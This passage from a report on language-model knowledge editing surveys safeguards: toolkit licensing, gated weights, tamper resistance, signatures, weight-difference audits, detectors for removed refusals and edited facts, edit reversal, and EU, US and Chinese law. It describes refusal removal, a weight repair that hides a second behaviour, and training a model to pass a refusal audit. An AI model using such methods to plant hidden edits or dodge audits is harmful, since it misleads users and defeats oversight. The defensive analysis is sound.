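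The researchers should record every attempt and score it on questions that participants haven't seen. They should separately count the people who succeed at least once and the people who finish with a model that works dependably. Before learning their scores, participants should also estimate how well the edit works and what else it changed. If people with the toolkit succeed more often but overlook more damage, that would show that the toolkit helps people make edits whose effects they don't fully understand.

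Suppose that 20% of people succeed without the toolkit and the researchers want to detect a rise to 35%. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size) and a 5% significance level, the number needed with and without the toolkit is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 135,

or 270 people in total. Finding out whether an agent reduces the toolkit's benefit by the same 15 points would take about four times as many. The trial would still measure only what people can do when someone asks them to, so estimating the number who would try to cause harm would require other evidence.

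## Access controls and checks on edited models

The people who publish editing software, release model weights, or host edited models can each set conditions or run checks. Nearly all of these controls work better against careless or casual editors than against determined ones.

### The toolkit and its demo

Xu and colleagues released EasyEdit2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. In their paper's ethics statement, they call for "rigorous safety inspections and ethical safeguards" when people steer models with the tool. They don't specify any inspections, and the licence doesn't require any.

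A licence that prohibited harmful uses would let the developers sue a company that broke it. It would do little against anonymous users, and it wouldn't apply to copies that people already hold under the present terms. Careful companies would also have to pay lawyers to read it.

The developers have more control over their online demo. They can choose which models to offer, refuse certain targets, keep logs and cap the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds 40% of the time, a visitor limited to two attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success, compared with 92% for five. But anyone with suitable hardware can run the same demo themselves with a single command, so the limits mainly affect people who lack the hardware or the patience, including students. Even small obstacles probably deter some misuse, since 10a Labs counted a sharp rise in the production of altered models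 after a one-step tool for removing refusals appeared.

The maintainers of the toolkit's library of ready-made vectors could also test whether each vector weakens refusals before they add it, since Li and Kasneci found that vectors meant for other traits can do this. The test would mostly protect well-meaning users, because people can easily share a vector elsewhere. For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a vector takes up about eight kilobytes at two bytes per number.

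### Who holds the weights

A company that keeps its weights private prevents outsiders from editing them, although employees with access still can. This is the most effective control here, but it also restricts legitimate users the most. Researchers can't study the model's internals, and an organisation with confidential records can't run the model on its own machines.

The company could still offer edits as a service. The shop owner with the curt model would send in the example about the late parcel. The company would make the edit on a copy it hosts, test it, log who asked for it, and withdraw it if something went wrong. But the shop would have to trust the company with its customers' messages.

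The company would have to test the edited model as well as screen the example, because even harmless training examples can weaken a model's refusals. False facts are harder to screen for than requests for harmful behaviour. A request to change the name of a firm's chief executive looks the same whether or not the firm has appointed someone new.

Gated downloads are a compromise in which people identify themselves and accept conditions before they receive the weights. The publisher gets a list of names and may deter some casual misuse, but the process delays everyone and excludes some people. The check also happens only once, before the download. Anyone who has the model can then edit it offline without the publisher or a regulator seeing, and can pass it on to people who never went through the gate.

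### Models that resist editing

Tamper-resistant training is meant to build protection into a model's weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained models against simulated attempts to remove their safeguards, and the safeguards then survived a range of further attempts. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported that a safeguard that looked durable in one evaluation could fail in a slightly different one.

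Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has given more lasting results. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text about biological threats, and the resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. Filtering works because the model never learned the material. It does not protect against a factual edit, because the person making the edit supplies the false answer.

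Most of this research aims to preserve refusals or keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Preventing changes to ordinary facts is a different goal, and it conflicts with people's freedom to adapt a model, which is one of the main reasons they want open weights.

In *Position*, Youssef and colleagues propose models whose general abilities would be damaged by any edit made without a private key. The developer would keep the key or give it to trusted organisations. They offer no design or experiment and acknowledge that building such models may be difficult. If this worked, it would stop the museum volunteer who corrected three dates as well as someone planting a lie. It would also have stopped researchers from finding the fault in ROME's code unless the keyholder had approved their work.

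Keyed editing is therefore still a proposal, and tamper-resistant training is experimental. Neither can protect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Signatures and edit records

A hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a user can check for edits by comparing a downloaded model's hash with the one its developer published. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved that exact file.

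A signature would have helped people recognise *PoisonGPT* as an imitation, because the edited file could not have carried the real developer's signature. But a signature proves only that a file is unchanged since someone signed it, so a valid signature does not rule out edits the publisher made before signing.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash published by the developer | The file matches the one the developer released | Whether that model is safe or accurate |
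| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved this file | Whether the keyholder is honest or tested the model |
| Provenance record | Which model, data and methods the uploader reports using | Whether the report is true and complete |
| Declaration of edits | Which changes the uploader admits to | Undeclared edits and side effects |

Youssef and colleagues suggest a voluntary badge for uploaders who disclose their editing method and the facts they changed. Sites would display models with the badge more prominently. Dishonest uploaders would leave out the edit they want to hide, but the museum volunteer would probably be glad to fill in the form. Other museums would then know which dates to check and might think to ask about other events in the same town.

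They also want sites to verify that a model results from the training its uploader describes. Repeating a long training run is expensive, but repeating most single edits takes seconds or minutes. If an uploader declares one ROME edit and its settings, the site can make the same edit to the signed original and compare the two files. Any difference larger than a rounding error would need an explanation. A site could therefore check declared edits quickly and reserve closer inspection for models whose makers declare nothing or report a long training run.

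Signatures on weights can't detect edits made through the prompt, because these leave the weights as the developer released them. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) considers a case where someone secretly adds a false fact to users' questions before they reach the model. The paper's method for undoing such edits adds specially trained tokens to the model's vocabulary, which users of a remote model can't do.

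### Comparing an edited model with its original

An auditor with a trustworthy copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the edited model. After a single ROME edit, the difference is zero except in one matrix, where it is a column times a row. The row depends on the key for the subject's name, so it contains information about which subject was edited. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that weight changes from methods of this kind can reveal the data they were meant to change.

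This is useful for auditors but bad for a company that edited a model to remove someone's private details, so the paper also presents a way to disguise the subject in the weight change. The same disguise could presumably hide a malicious edit, so protecting privacy this way could make auditing harder.

Subtraction is less informative if the uploader has also fine-tuned the model, as in the example of a news summariser with a hidden political edit. The suspicious change may then be one among thousands of legitimate ones. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains networks that take other models' weights as input, detect fine-tuning and identify which weights it changed. Its method had half the error of earlier networks of the same type at identifying the changed weights, but the tests were small and controlled. Finding the changed weights also doesn't establish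 what the change does.

*A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) describes a small change to a model's weights that greatly improved its mathematics. The researchers used the same weights to add a harmless second behaviour, printing a marker under certain conditions. The model kept the improvement and rarely printed the marker on ordinary prompts. A recipient who checked only that few weights had changed and that the mathematics was better would have accepted the edit. The experiment covered one repair to one model, so it shows that such a combination is possible but not how common it is.

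Large language models can do some of this auditing themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave language models the weights of several small networks as plain text, told them that one network was poisoned (trained to misbehave), and asked which one. OpenAI's Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the network was poisoned throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it was poisoned only in later fine-tuning. The language models could rarely tell what the poisoned network did. Fine-tuning is closer to an edit than full training is, and a single edit may leave a smaller trace than either. A real auditor also wouldn't know in advance that one of the models was poisoned.

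### Screening for missing refusals

Sites that host models could look for one common alteration, the removal of refusals. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combined two measurements that compare a suspect model with its original. The first is the difference between the suspect model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, divided by the same difference in the original. This ratio is near 1 for an intact model and falls towards 0 as refusals disappear. The second is the share of the weight change that a rank-one matrix (a single column times a row) can account for.

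The second measurement doesn't show the purpose of a change. A ROME edit would get the maximum score on the matrix it changes whether it corrected a date or added a lie. Combining the two measurements worked better than using either alone. In a test on 57 models without refusals and 37 with harmless changes, the combined score caught 53 of the 57. When Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and tested it on others, the combined score caught 90% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

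Suppose a site screens 1,000 modified models and 50 of them have lost their refusals. At those rates, it would flag about 45 of the 50, along with about 105 harmless models, so only 30% of the flagged models would have lost their refusals. Hurtado recommends reviewing flagged models rather than rejecting them. The study included no harmless models with strengthened refusals, so a company that used the one-refusal repair might face a higher false alarm rate than the study found.

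The audit compares each model with its true original, so someone other than the uploader has to supply the original. This gives signatures a second use, because a copy signed by the developer can be trusted as the original. Hurtado also showed that a model's owner could deliberately train it to pass the audit while still answering harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce this result in six test models, so the audit should catch many people who aren't trying to evade it.

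### Detecting an edited fact

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper by Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, studies how to tell whether a particular answer comes from a model's original training or from an edit. The researchers edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL and trained a simple classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited. For each fact, the classifier used the model's final activations and the probabilities of its 1,000 most likely next words.

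The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier found. MALMEN is a successor to MEND that makes many edits at once.

| Method | GPT-J, ZsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, ZsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
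| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |

On models with no edits, the same procedure scored 46% to 50%, so the lowest MEND result is barely better than guessing. ROME's edits are easy to find because they make the new answer unusually probable. The classifier was trained only on the two original models but also worked on their instruction-tuned versions. This is useful because an auditor will often have the original model but no list of edits to the modified version.

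The classifier would be less useful for finding a single false edit than these scores suggest. Its best result was for ROME on GPT-J with ZsRE, where 98.6% of the facts it flagged had been edited and it found 97.4% of the edits. If half of the test facts were edited, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the others. At that rate, an auditor who checked 10,000 facts in a model with one edit would get about 140 false alarms, and would find the edit only if the edited fact was among those checked.

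Using the classifier also requires the auditor to know which editing method to look for. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) repeated this kind of test on GPT-2 XL and found high accuracy for ROME and MEMIT. However, classifiers trained on some methods did not generalise well to others.

### Tracing and reversing edits

An auditor who doesn't know which facts to check could try to read the edit from the weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, did this without the original version of the edited matrix. They put 600 matrices from their own edits into the model, one at a time, and trained one layer until the model responded to a fixed, meaningless input with the answer that each edit had planted. When a new edited matrix is put in, the model should then produce the planted answer.

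To reverse an edit, they used the fact that any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each a column times a row:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The numbers σ give the size of each piece, largest first. ROME adds one strong piece of this form, which usually ends up among the largest. Removing the first few pieces should therefore undo most of the edit and keep most of the model's knowledge.

| Method and model | Planted answer identified | Original answer restored |
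|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% |

Tracing works very well on ROME and fails on AlphaEdit, probably because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less dominant. Even a successful trace gives only the planted answer, so an auditor who learns that someone planted "Glasgow" still has to find out what should be there. A separate classifier chose the type of fact, such as a birthplace or an employer, from 30 possibilities. It was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL but only 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

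The last column makes the reversal method look better than it is. It counts an answer as restored if the next piece of text matches the original, and it uses the number of removed pieces that gave the best score. Someone who didn't know the original answers couldn't choose that number. On Qwen2.5, about a quarter of the planted answers survived even at the best setting. In one example, the model still attributed the BMW 5 Series to Nissan.

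Reversing a ROME edit on Llama 3 required removing 15 pieces, and the model then did about as well on six general tasks as it had with the edit. The best result for AlphaEdit required removing 2,162 of a possible 4,096 pieces from each edited matrix. The tests of general ability didn't cover that case, so we can conclude little from the 64% about whether the model was still usable.

*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* concludes that weight edits are difficult to undo without the original model. This is too pessimistic for ROME on GPT-2 XL but about right for newer methods and models. Anyone who has the original can restore it, so reversing a hidden edit is most valuable when the model also has a useful improvement that restoring the original would remove. These experiments added only edits, so they did not test that case.

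### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, including documentation and a copyright policy. Someone who modifies another company's model may also become a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This threshold comes from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

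A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token of text, about two to compute the output and four to work out the adjustments. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore used about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is about 2.4 × 10²³. An edit that runs 50 tokens through the same model for 25 steps uses about

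6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 50 × 25 = 6 × 10¹³ operations.

It would take about four billion such edits to reach the threshold. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, according to the law firm Freshfields. Reaching that would still take more than 500 million edits. Methods that need preparation also fall far short. Training MEND's helper networks for a day on a processor doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would use less than a thousandth of the first threshold.

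Compute thresholds miss single-example edits because these edits use too little compute to reach them. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also catch almost every hobbyist and small business that fine-tunes a model, most of whom do nothing dangerous. Compute is a poor measure of harm because removing a model's refusals can take the same number of operations as correcting a date.

The rule is open to some argument. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, describes compute as only an indication. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A small edit that removed a very powerful model's safeguards might meet that test. The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

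When someone becomes a provider by modifying a model, the Commission limits their duties to the modification itself. For example, they must record the changes and any new training data. This record would be very helpful to anyone who downloads an edited model, but the rule requires it only for changes far larger than an edit. The Act also exempts many open models from some duties, but only if their licences allow modification, so it partly rewards developers for making their models editable.

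Other parts of the Act don't depend on compute. Youssef and colleagues point to Article 15, which requires measures against malicious alteration of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions. The article protects the people those systems affect, but it places no duties on someone who edits a model at home. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect only in 2028.

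Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These powers apply to the companies that release large models but barely affect the people who edit them.

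American rules leave a similar gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the total for the model in the example. A person who edits someone else's model doesn't become its developer under that test. The state's separate AI Transparency Act mainly covers marking AI-generated images, video and audio, so it wouldn't reveal a false fact in a text model.

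China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public, regardless of how much compute was used. A company that offers the public a service built on an edited model is responsible for what the service generates, however small the edit. The measures don't apply to people who develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, but these don't show whether the model was edited.
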